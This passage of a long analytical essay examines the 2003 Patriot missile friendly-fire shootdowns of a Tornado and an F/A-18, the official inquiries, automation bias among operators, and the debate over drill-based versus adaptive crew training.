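- **Links.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached its battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.
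- **Codes.** The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
- **Routes and instructions.** The planners of the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. The instructions for aircrew flying without a working transponder were misleading.

The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than the board's list implies. If a power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either. The board said only that the lack of codes made the accident more probable.

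Early reports blamed the dead airmen. Government Executive repeated a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft entering Kuwait, and Riggs recalls that the first account to reach the battery he was with also blamed the aircrew. The RAF board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures and that the navigator had not switched off the transponder.

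US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British version is more convincing because a broken transponder only leaves an aircraft unidentified, and the aircraft was classified as a missile because the criteria were broad.

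### An F-16 fires on a battery

On 24 March, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery's radar for an enemy one and fired on it. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* reports that the pilot was flying south of Baghdad in an F-16CJ, a version that specialises in attacking air defence radars, when a cockpit warning indicated a missile system. The pilot's missile damaged the Patriot radar but hurt nobody. In a Register article that the AI Incident Database reprints, Riggs, who was with the battery, recalled a sudden white light that everyone around him took for an Iraqi mortar attack.

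Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover and the radar had misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, this was the clearest case of unsupervised automation in the war, since nobody was at the consoles to stop a launch. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, says only that an aircraft fired on a battery its pilot believed to be an enemy missile system.

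Other pilots had learned to fear Patriot. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, when a Patriot radar locked onto their aircraft, some released chaff to confuse the radar, manoeuvred hard and called the airborne control aircraft to get the battery to break off.

### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but, Hawley explains, had them put their launchers on standby. The system could then track a target, classify it and work through the engagement, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This kept the speed needed against ballistic missiles and added a human step just before launch.

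On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid, accompanied by a second F/A-18. (Aviation Safety Network's user-edited record, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives the time in Iraq as 00:45 on 3 April.) Near Karbala the two jets passed over the Army's 3rd Infantry Division, which was advancing on Baghdad under the protection of Patriot batteries. Intelligence officers had told the Patriot soldiers to expect chemical missile attacks there.

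The events that followed took seconds, and the order comes from Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004):

1. One battery identified an incoming Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's control van.
2. The battalion also designated the track as a missile.
3. A second battery, nearer the front, detected a missile as well, and concluded that it and the troops it was protecting were the target.
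4. The battalion ordered the second battery to act, and two interceptors left their launchers.

According to the summary, operators at all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Radars of the same type, running similar software in the same electronic interference, can easily make the same mistake, so the soldiers may have counted one error as three independent detections.

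Riggs's sources in the Army added details about the second battery, Echo. Its display showed a highly credible ballistic missile, unlike any false track the soldiers had seen, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The crews' experience of false tracks in Kuwait may therefore have worked against them, because this one didn't look like the false tracks they knew.

The tactical director in the battalion's van then gave an order that Hawley reports as "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant it as preparation, and in semi-automatic mode an operator would still have had to authorize the shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software had already accepted the track as a target, so the system fired when a launcher became ready.

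Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The standby arrangement had made this mistake possible by moving the decision to fire from the engage switch to the launcher's status without changing the words of the order, so a routine instruction to get ready became the instruction to shoot. Central Command found that soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status", as NBC News Clone quotes it, but the published summary doesn't specify which procedures.

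White radioed that he could see two missiles launch, and tried to evade them. Navy officials told his father that the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than 10 seconds. In the Patriot van, the crew saw that the target they had taken for a missile was gone, and celebrated.

Sources disagree about what the crews saw. Central Command said operators mistook the jet for a missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track with no object on it. The interceptor, a PAC-3 with its own radar seeker, reached the area, found no missile, and homed on the F/A-18 instead. The Army's own history of the air defence command in the war gives Hawley's account some support. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the history describes electronic signals interfering with one another in "cluttered cyberspace"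 as a possible contributor to the shootdown.

The disagreement affects whether the crew could have caught the error. Operators can call up a page of data on a track, including its speed, but Riggs reports that nobody had time to look at it before the launch. If the software had misclassified a jet, the page would have exposed the error by showing a speed far too slow for a ballistic missile, but a false track made by interference might have shown a believable speed. The question is unlikely to be settled now, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working that night.

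Riggs's sources describe two other crews that held fire. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery saw the second F/A-18's track change from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers were farther back and had more time, so they examined the flight data and did not fire. The next day, while Echo Battery was out of contact with its battalion, its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had authority to shoot, but its officers did not because they distrusted the system. These accounts come from unnamed sources through one reporter. If they are accurate, crews with the same certification could doubt the system when they had time to check the data or when a recent disaster had made them wary.

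### What the American inquiries concluded

Central Command decided that White's death warranted no disciplinary action, although an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. The board's reports are classified, but Hawley had access to them and quotes the board's criticism that training stressed "rote drills" over judgment.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army commander at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory for a separate study of how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Over a summer and autumn the researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They traced the shootdowns to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers had automated tasks without working out what would be left for people to do, and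 nobody had told the users how the software failed. Hawley describes the result as a broad conceptual explanation. He had held this explanation since 1992, and the study had no comparison group of crews trained differently.

The lessons-learned centre's briefing focused on identification. Exercises in the region before the war had shown that units could positively identify too few aircraft. Transponders sometimes failed to answer because too many systems were challenging them at once. The centre recommended that units rely more on agreed procedures, such as safe areas for friendly aircraft, and operate their systems manually. It wrote that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, told Government Executive that joint tests had revealed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the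 early 1990s.

The Defense Science Board (2005) published an unclassified summary of its ten-month study of Patriot's performance. It judged missile defence in the war a substantial success, since Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight sure interceptions and one probable. In the friendly-fire incidents, it found three shortfalls. The first was Mode 4, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was the lack of a shared air picture among Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol, whose software operators had learned to trust. This approach suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly aircraft.

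The task force recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. The task force, the RAF board and Hawley all cite training, but only as one of several causes. A working transponder would have prevented the Tornado shootdown whatever the Patriot crew's training, though a crew trained to wait might have prevented it even with the transponder broken. These facts are not enough to estimate how often better training would prevent future shootdowns.

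### Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which they shot down. Mistakes therefore made up 18 per cent of their engagements, a rate General Vane found unacceptable. The error rate was much lower when measured against all coalition flights. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) during the campaign, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), so Patriot crews shot down about one aircraft in every 20,500 sorties.

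The two figures differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Dividing 41,000 sorties by nine missiles gives more than 4,500 friendly flights for every real target (the Defense Science Board rounds this to 4,000 to one). Suppose that the system engages every real missile and wrongly engages a friendly flight with probability *p*. The expected share of engagements that are mistakes is then

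41,000*p* ÷ (41,000*p* + 9).

With *p* at one in 20,500, the share of engagements that were wrong is 2 ÷ 11, or 18 per cent. Cutting that share to 1 per cent in the same war would require *p* to be 22 times lower, about one in 450,000. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the kind of mass attack that automatic mode was meant for, the original error rate would have made only 2 of 902 engagements wrong, about 0.2 per cent. The same equipment and crews would then have looked excellent rather than dangerous.

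Sorties are only a rough denominator. Many flights never came within range of a Patriot radar. Others passed several batteries on the way out and again on the way home, and each battery could have made a mistake. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur. If Hawley is right that interference produced the track in the F/A-18 case, the number of flights is not a natural denominator there.

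The two shootdowns also undercount the software's errors, because they leave out those that the crews stopped. Neither percentage includes the near miss in Kuwait or the tracks on which Alpha and Echo held fire. The number of engagements, 11, is also small. If each is treated as an independent trial, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of mistakes runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

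For an operator at the console, the useful question is how likely a symbol on the screen is to be what it appears to be. The US engagements divide as follows:

| What the system had classified the track as | Engagements | Actually a missile | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 | 1 |

US crews fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile only once in the war, and it was the British Tornado. A soldier who has spent months on simulated battles full of hostile tracks will expect the symbol on the display to be right, and the crew that night had no training in false alarms.

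## The charge that crews were drilled and not taught to judge

The Army board of inquiry into the two shootdowns wrote that the training Patriot units received before they deployed emphasised "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment". It also wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" to give to crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The board's report is classified, so readers outside the Army know these findings only through short quotations that Hawley and his colleagues published. The quotations all include "rote drills" but differ slightly on what the drills displaced. The 2007 report by Hawley and Mares gives "high-level judgment," while Hawley's 2017 account gives "critical thinking and problem solving," which is probably a paraphrase.

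It is also unclear what the board meant by "limited standard". Hawley and Mares take it to mean Table VIII. A year earlier, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) had used the same sentence to support a different point, that a soldier could pass each task on a list without understanding how to fight an air battle. Both readings may be right. Without the full text, it is hard to tell whether the board was criticising one test, the whole course of training or the Army's decision to send crews to war on the basis of that training. How much weight the board gave to training, compared with software, radio links and rules of engagement, is not public either.

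### The Patriot Vigilance project

Most of the public argument comes from Patriot Vigilance, a study that General Vane requested from the Army Research Laboratory in spring 2004. Vane had read the boards' conclusions and believed that human performance was part of the problem. He complained of operators' "lack of vigilance", their "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed and their "absolute trust in automation".

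Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable". He did not want another reconstruction of the final minutes. The researchers followed published methods for investigating human error and for case studies in their reading, interviews and observation. They briefed Vane in October 2004.

This approach let them examine decisions made twenty years before the war. But they and the people they interviewed already knew the outcome, and they started from a general's diagnosis of it. In hindsight, it is easier to find a chain of decisions that led to a disaster than to notice similar decisions that did not.

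Hawley set out the team's causal model in 2007. In outline, it has six steps:

1. Patriot's designers practised what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation", leaving operators whatever the software could not handle without checking how reliable the software and crew would be together.
2. Developers kept pursuing technical fixes for the misclassified tracks that tests had revealed, and users either did not hear about the problem or did little about it.
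3. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, users stopped pressing the developers for better classification. They went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, and trusting it became the norm.
4. Units prepared for air battles much as they prepared for moving and setting up equipment. They assessed crews on routine drills, which persuaded crews and commanders that the crews were ready to fight.
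5. The Army assigned inexperienced people to key positions in the battery and battalion vans.
6. By the start of the war, operators were therefore prone to automation bias.

The crews come last in this chain, and Hawley warns against blaming them too much because they "did what they had been trained to do".

Test reports support the second step in the chain, while the third and fourth rest mainly on interviews, observation and the boards' findings. The link from training to automation bias has the weakest support, because the model is not based on any measurement of how much crews trusted the system before the war, or of whether the crews that drilled most also trusted it most.

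### Skills, rules and knowledge

The case against drills depends on Rasmussen's division of work into three kinds of performance. Hawley and Mares use it to explain why a training method can suit one part of a Patriot soldier's job and fail in another.

| Kind of performance | What the operator does | Patriot example | What repetition adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Carries out a practised action with little conscious thought | Operating the console | Speed and fewer slips |
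| Rule-based | Recognises a known cue and follows the procedure for it | Comparing two traces to classify a jammer | Quicker recognition and fewer missed steps |
| Knowledge-based | Works out what is happening when no rule clearly fits | Deciding whether a "missile" is really an aircraft | Little, unless the cases vary |

Setting up a launcher involves the first two kinds of performance. The crew follows a fixed sequence of steps, and if something goes wrong, there is usually a rule for what to do next. Two good crews will do the job in nearly the same way, so an evaluator can assess them with a checklist and a stopwatch.

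An air battle has no fixed sequence of steps, because each action depends on what the crew has just seen. Suppose a track has the symbol for a hostile missile but seems too slow. One crew might ask the battalion who is flying in the area, another might send a second friend-or-foe challenge, and a third might call up the data page and read the speed. All three might correctly decide to hold fire. Hawley and colleagues call this "equifinality", meaning that several paths through the job lead to essentially the same result. Grading crews with a checklist based on one of these paths would penalize the other two, and grading them by time would favor whichever crew made the fewest checks.

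Hawley and colleagues argue that the Army trained crews for air battles as though these battles were another kind of set-up task. They rely on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure, and do not recommend that crews deliberate slowly and carefully. In Klein's account, an expert notices cues, recognises a familiar pattern, recalls what worked before, and quickly imagines how the same action would turn out this time, without listing and comparing options.

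Judgment of this kind is fast and, like drilled skill, takes a great deal of practice. The difference is mostly in how much the practice cases vary. A crew that has fought a hundred simulated battles in which every missile symbol was a missile has learned that pattern well, and will quickly see a missile even when the symbol is wrong. It would also need to have seen false missiles to recognise anything else.

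The expert also needs what psychologists call a mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets a person predict what will happen next. Hawley and Mares cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's point that people who lack one do as they were told without knowing why, which works until something unexpected happens.

### Passing every task

Hawley and colleagues thought it "entirely possible" for a trainee to meet the standard for every task in sequence and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. A soldier can pass separate tasks by knowing the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, reciting the self-defence rule and carrying out an engagement within the time limit, without having to ask whether an enemy aircraft is close enough to have launched such a missile. The soldier could have all the knowledge needed to ask that question and still never have practised putting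 it together.

This helps to explain why Hawley and Mares's interviewees compared Table VIII to a learner's permit. A learner practises beside an experienced driver, but a Table VIII crew could go to war without an expert in the van. Hawley and Mares do not say how many people made the comparison or what jobs they held.

Passing could also mislead the crew itself. Klein and a colleague, Linda Pierce, coined "experiosclerosis" for crews' belief that they are experts because they are good at the routines. They also criticised using the Army's "crawl, walk, run" method to keep trainees from making mistakes, since people learn a good deal from mistakes. Commanders could be misled too. According to Hawley's 2017 account, successful drills had become the working measure of whether a crew was ready.

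In 2005, Hawley and colleagues raised the more basic question of why a system should have human operators at all. If designers can completely specify a task in advance, a computer will do it faster and more reliably than a person. People add value when the situation is unpredictable or ambiguous. An operator who has learned only to carry out a fixed sequence therefore adds little to Patriot's software and is likely to fail in the same situations. In 2017, Hawley similarly called crews who had trained mainly on rote drills "brittle" in the same sense as the system's algorithms.

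Yet the same researchers described much of the air defence training they watched in units as "more like free play", in which trainees fought through a scenario without close supervision or much feedback. In their view, such practice did little to build skill. So soldiers may have had tightly structured practice at setting up the battery and too little structure at the console. The phrase "rote drills" fits the setup training better than the console training, and reducing the number of drills would not have provided the missing coaching.

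### The case for drills

The most obvious argument for drills is that crews must act quickly. With perhaps 25 seconds to decide on a ballistic missile, as in the example of the port, a crew doesn't have time to search for a switch or discuss who should call the battalion. Automatic mode performs the launch, but people still have to put launchers in the right state, notice faults and respond to orders. A crew that does these things without thinking has more attention left for the track.

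The effects of stress strengthen this argument. Overlearning, which is practice that continues after a person can already do a task correctly, generally slows forgetting, although the benefit fades. This matters for air battle skills, which the trainers of 5-7 ADA regard as highly perishable. Stress also tends to narrow attention and to disrupt deliberate reasoning more than well-practised actions. But a crew under pressure tends to do whatever it has practised most, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to engage early, so overlearning is a reason to choose carefully what crews repeat.

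Serving air defenders have also defended procedure and repetition. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, for the Army-sponsored study *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. Most did not consider identifying tracks a problem as long as crews followed established procedures, and some pointed out that the process does not depend on a single soldier's judgment. Some also said that repeated air battles with many targets or frequent interruptions helped operators avoid "attentional tunneling", or fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest.

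Procedures work best when the information they depend on is available, and the soldiers expected identification to become harder when a crew lost its main communications, had to divide its attention or knew too little about how different objects fly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in such a situation, because it reached its battalion through another battery's radio relay.

A common standard has practical value too. Soldiers join and leave units constantly, and someone who learned the same sequence elsewhere can join a crew without negotiating every step. A battalion that sends an order to several batteries also needs them to respond in the same way. The critics also want uniform standards in schools and units, and they regard competence in the basics as the foundation for judgment. Hawley and Mares object to "rote drills" as a way of training people to fight the air battle,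 but they accept crew drills for some air defence jobs.

The hardest argument for the critics to answer is that distrusting the automation can let missiles through. Hawley accepts that in a saturation attack by many ballistic missiles, operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. If ten missiles appear at once and the crew has 25 seconds to launch against all of them, an operator who spends five seconds checking each track will engage only five in time.

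A rough calculation shows how much the value of checking depends on the war. Let *r* be the number of friendly aircraft that the system wrongly offers as targets for each real missile. Let *c* be the share of those errors that a check would catch, and *d* the share of real missiles that would get through because the check took too long. If losing a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting one missile through, checking is worthwhile when

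*c* × *r* > *d*.

In 2003 there were two such errors for nine missiles, counting only the errors that ended in a launch. If a mistaken launch and a missed missile did equal harm, a check that caught half of the errors would have been worth making unless it let through more than one real missile in nine. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the system had still made two errors, the same check would have been worth making only if it let through fewer than one in 900. The harm is not actually equal, since a missile may land in empty desert or hit a crowded barracks, but the threshold would still differ a hundredfold between the two cases. Commanders who prepared crews for a mass missile attack had a reason to teach them to fire quickly, but they were wrong to apply that habit to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

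Distrust is also hard to reverse. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in which operators' trust recovered slowly after an automated system failed. The Air Force showed a similar distrust when it withdrew Patriot's permission to fire in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to wait for authorization, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. He considered it lucky that Iraq launched no more missiles that needed intercepting.

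### Would better-trained crews have held fire?

The Tornado case supports the critics best because, according to the Ministry of Defence summary, a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. The crew didn't have to identify it correctly. Training that included false alarms might well have given the crew a reason to wait.

Even so, the crew saw what appeared to be a missile coming straight at it and had no wider air picture. A more expert crew might have doubted the symbol and still fired, because waiting could have killed them if the missile was real.

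The F/A-18 case is harder to judge. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that there was enough evidence, after the missiles had launched, to terminate the engagement. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias". His defence of the director somewhat weakens his criticism of the training, because if the evidence was too weak for anyone to act on, better training would not have saved the aircraft. He could reply that an expert might have noticed what a drilled crew could not. That may be true, but it depends on what an expert would have seen on the screens that night, and the battalion's data recorders were not working.

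If Riggs's sources are right, crews in Alpha and Echo batteries held fire on false tracks. Those crews presumably had similar training, so the circumstances of a decision may matter as much as the preparation for it.

Several aspects of the crews' preparation also changed together, which makes the criticism harder to assess. Government Executive reported the lessons-learned centre's complaint about too much concentration on ballistic missiles, which concerns the subject of the training and not the method. The training was short. Hawley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a new officer could qualify for the control van in about eight months and a new enlisted operator in about nine. More than half of the enlisted soldiers' 19-week course covered maintenance. Crews might have done better with longer training by the same methods, more drills on aircraft, or more experienced people in the van.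 The shootdowns can't show which change would have helped most.

Two incidents are also too few to estimate a rate reliably. If a war like this one produces two such shootdowns on average, and they occur independently, the chance of having none is about 14 per cent. The same Army with the same training could therefore have had no such shootdowns, and poor training might have looked adequate. If better training cut the average to one, the chance of two or more would still be about 26 per cent, so a large improvement in training could easily go unnoticed.

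A direct test would put crews with different training through the same simulated battles that include friendly aircraft the software labels as missiles, and count the wrong shots and the missed missiles. The Patriot Vigilance project did not make this comparison.

The researchers found support in the work of the US Navy, which spent more than ten years studying decisions of this kind after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy concluded that training should develop adaptive decision-making and address teams as well as individuals. This makes the Army critics' diagnosis more credible, although a warship's combat centre has more people than a Patriot van and different equipment. Hawley and colleagues were cautious about how much training could achieve, writing in 2006 that it was "not clear" whether even well-prepared operators could learn to trust the automation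 in some situations and doubt it in others.

### Did the drills cause the trust?

Critics of the training make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the drills made crews trust the machine. The other is that crews trusted it for other reasons and the drills did nothing to correct that trust.

Hawley and Mares come close to the causal claim when they write that a "crew drill mentality" almost guarantees a drift into unthinking procedure. A plausible mechanism is that each time a crew sees a hostile symbol, fires and gets a good result, the link between the symbol and the shot becomes stronger. After enough repetitions, the operator may stop considering that the symbol could be wrong.

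Hawley's causal model supports a weaker version of the charge. In the model, the 1991 war and the branch's habits had already created trust in the system, and training "exacerbated" it. The RAF board said that crews were trained to trust the system, which suggests that trust was part of what instructors taught. Instructors could teach that lesson through drills, lectures or open-ended exercises, and they could also use drills to teach suspicion, for example by having operators read out a track's speed before every launch.

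Crews can also come to trust automation without being drilled to do so. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Ericka Rovira and others which found that operators check the underlying information less carefully when a system offers them a decision. The same research suggests that the more reliable the automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. Hawley and colleagues also cite Klein's warning that new users of such systems become passive and never learn to search for information themselves. Even a crew well trained in judgment would be exposed to both effects during months of watching a system that is nearly always right.

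The soldiers of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, are evidence against the strong claim that drill training caused crews to trust the system. After seeing false missiles in Kuwait, they learned to distrust their screens within weeks. Experience of the system's errors seems to have overcome whatever the drills had instilled, although it did not save Lieutenant White.

The 2019 interviews support this, with some reservations. Drzymala and colleagues asked soldiers to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with eight as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average score, 6.9, while automation bias was close to the bottom at 3.0. Most soldiers said their training had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply defer to the system. Yet the researchers found that soldiers learned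 to operate the system mainly as a set of procedures. If the soldiers were right about themselves, soldiers trained mainly in procedures can still have a healthy suspicion of the machine.

People are poor judges of their own automation bias, however. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried about it more than the others did. The researchers suspected that knowing more about Patriot made soldiers more aware of the danger, though their groups were too small to test this. They also concluded that what looks like blind acceptance can come from ignorance. An operator who doesn't know how a maintenance fault or enemy jamming distorts the picture has no grounds for rejecting it.

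The claim that drills failed to correct misplaced trust therefore has better support than the claim that they created it. Units could keep the drills if they only left the trust uncorrected, and add what was missing, starting with an account of which tracks the software gets wrong. If the drills created the trust, units would have to cut them back and accept slower crews. The crews of 2003 were not told in advance how and why the software would fail. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Christopher Wickens and others in which people who had such a warning coped with imperfect automation.

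Drills could cover part of this gap too, since a crew can rehearse a response to a known false track. Critics answer with Rasmussen's warning that once an abnormal event enters the training programme, repetition turns it into another routine. Crews then learn to handle that one fault without learning to expect others. A drill based on the Tornado might have taught crews to question an anti-radiation missile symbol but left them just as ready to believe the ballistic missile track that appeared ten days later.

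## The training proposed in place of drills

Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory wanted to train crews to cope with false tracks that nobody had anticipated. In 2006 Hawley and colleagues described how to do this, and a year later Hawley and Mares turned the ideas into a guide for battalion commanders and their training officers. They kept the gunnery tables and the drills for moving and setting up the battery, but changed the training for the air battle, which they wanted soldiers to learn in two stages.

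### Routine expertise, then adaptive expertise

The early stage gives crews routine expertise, meaning reliable performance in situations that are what they appear to be. Soldiers learn the facts about the system, practise at the console, and then fight standard air battles as a crew. Once a crew can handle a range of these battles, with "No tricks and few ambiguities", Hawley and Mares call it a "novice crew". They put crews that have passed Table VIII at this level.

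The later stage aims to build adaptive expertise, the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal and work out what to do. Crews fight increasingly unusual and difficult practice battles while an expert watches and explains their mistakes. It makes sense to put this stage later, because an operator needs to know what an ordinary jet looks like on the screen to notice when one looks odd.

The scheme fits poorly with the rule that a unit may go to war after Table VIII, because the Army would still be sending crews that the researchers define as novices. Hawley and colleagues wrote that the way units count qualified crews would have to change, and they weren't certain that the Army's personnel system could handle that.

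They also left open whether soldiers should start on the real console. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an automated system is often a poor place to learn. In a manual system, a beginner can move from easy tasks to hard ones, but automation takes over most tasks and leaves little to practise. A Patriot trainee whose software classifies every track may never learn how to classify one. Starting on a simpler simulator, where people do the classifying, might help. Brooke Macnamara, a psychologist at Purdue University, has similarly suggested that surgeons might do some of their training without AI tools.

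### How the scenario cycle works

In air battle training, the scenarios are most of the curriculum, since crews learn only what the simulated battles make them do. Hawley and colleagues adapted a cycle for building such scenarios from a 1998 chapter by Janis Cannon-Bowers and others:

1. **Analyse the job.** Trainers work out what operators have to do against today's threats. Many skip this and update an old task list, which is risky for a system like Patriot that has changed its main mission. The Defense Science Board, in a 2003 report on training, called poor job analysis an "original sin" that haunts Army training for the life of a system.
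2. **List the skills and set objectives.** "Fight the air battle" is too broad to teach. "Recognise when a track's speed doesn't fit its symbol" is a skill that a trainer can teach and check.
3. **Write the scenario events.** Each objective needs an event that calls for the skill. If every symbol in the scenario is correct, the crew gets no practice in questioning symbols.
4. **Define measures and standards.** A measure describes behaviour that an evaluator can see, such as an operator opening a track's data page. A standard sets how well or how soon the operator must do it. Hawley and Mares want standards for single tasks first, and then for the whole job or a large part of it.
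5. **Diagnose the performance.** Suppose a crew shot down a friendly jet. It may have missed the cue, or seen the cue and not known what it meant, or asked the battalion and got no answer. Each of these failures needs a different remedy.
6. **Hold an after-action review.** The coach goes through the battle with the crew and explains why each decision was good or bad. The crew then repeats the parts that went badly, preferably straight away.

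An omission at the start of the cycle carries into every later step. Hawley and Mares note that the tasks on 5-7 ADA's gunnery tables come from Patriot's job and task analysis. None of the 82 tasks mentions a misclassified track, so the gap may have started with the analysis rather than with the battalion's trainers.

The cycle also takes a lot of preparation. The researchers thought a scenario stopped being useful after about three uses with the same soldiers. A crew that fights two simulated battles a week for 40 weeks fights 80 battles, so its trainers would need about 27 scenarios, each with its own events, measures and standards. Trainers can reuse a scenario with another crew, but soldiers in the same battalion may have already heard about it from the first crew.

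### Coaches and crews

Hawley and colleagues argue that experience alone does not produce expertise. They rely on the psychologist Anders Ericsson's idea of deliberate practice, in which people practise selected skills under a coach who gives immediate, specific feedback. They wanted coaches who had worked recently at a Patriot console and who could also teach, since many good operators can't.

This kind of training takes many experienced instructors. The academy of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had roughly two for each student, all retired controllers. One advised the student during the simulation while the other checked separate skills. The Patriot programme was meant to produce experts, but it also needed them from the start. It had no comparable supply because, by Hawley's account, the Army had lowered the experience level of its crews after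 1991.

Skilled individuals don't automatically make a skilled crew. Hawley and Mares suggested borrowing crew resource management, the training airlines use to teach cockpit crews to share information, divide work and catch each other's errors. They listed seven elements: mission planning, task management, situation awareness, coordination, communication, risk management and tactics.

On the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, an order to get ready became an order to fire. A crew in the habit of checking unclear orders might have replied that the system would shoot as soon as a launcher was ready, even if nobody had recognised the track as false.

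Army aviation provides some evidence for this kind of training. Hawley and Mares report that in a study of Apache attack helicopter crews (Grubb and others, 1995), coordination training produced results equivalent to keeping the same people together. That would suit Patriot units, where turnover often breaks up crews. But an Apache crew is two people in one aircraft, while a Patriot engagement can involve people in several vans who communicate by radio. Hawley and Mares claim only that such training "appears to compensate somewhat" for the loss of a permanent crew.

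### Unbriefed surprises

In its classified report on Patriot, the Defense Science Board also recommended training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", meaning events that nobody has warned the crew about. The phrase is public because the Army Research Laboratory quoted it. The board's unclassified summary mentions only changes to training in general.

Hawley and colleagues agreed with the recommendation but thought that surprises alone would not be enough. A trainer can't simulate a fault that nobody has discovered, and can't reliably simulate one that engineers have predicted but never seen. That leaves faults that have already happened, such as those of 2003. Repetition could turn these into routine, and Hawley and Mares also cite the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's warning that crews may think the few surprises they meet in training are the only things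 that can go wrong.

Crews therefore need to learn why the software makes mistakes as well as what its past mistakes looked like. Hawley and colleagues draw on John Lee and Katrina See, who recommended teaching operators how reliable a system is, what causes its errors, and when those errors are likely. The aim is for crews to adjust their trust to the situation. For example, they might trust a ballistic missile symbol on a quiet night but doubt the same symbol when several nearby radars could be interfering with one another. This training requires the Army to find out where the software fails and to tell its soldiers honestly.

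The researchers also wanted units to develop a habit of wariness. They took the idea from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's work on "high-reliability organisations", such as nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres. These organisations study near misses closely and let the person with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank. An FAA manager told Hawley's team that 99.9 per cent reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day. Patriot's error rate in 2003 was lower than the 0.1 per cent this implies, at about 0.005 per cent of friendly sorties by a crude measure, but its wrong launches killed three airmen.

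One experiment offers some support for training with disruptions. In *Training adaptive teams*, 26 teams flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which tested how well they adapted to new conditions. Some teams had learned standard procedures, some had learned each other's jobs, and some had trained while the experimenters disrupted their usual ways of coordinating. The teams trained with disruptions did best on two of the three tests, and the teams that had learned procedures adapted least. This comes closer to directly comparing drill with surprise than anything the Patriot researchers had. However, it was a small laboratory study, with eight or nine teams in each group, and it tested how well teams coordinated rather than whether they would doubt a computer.

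### Learning from the Navy

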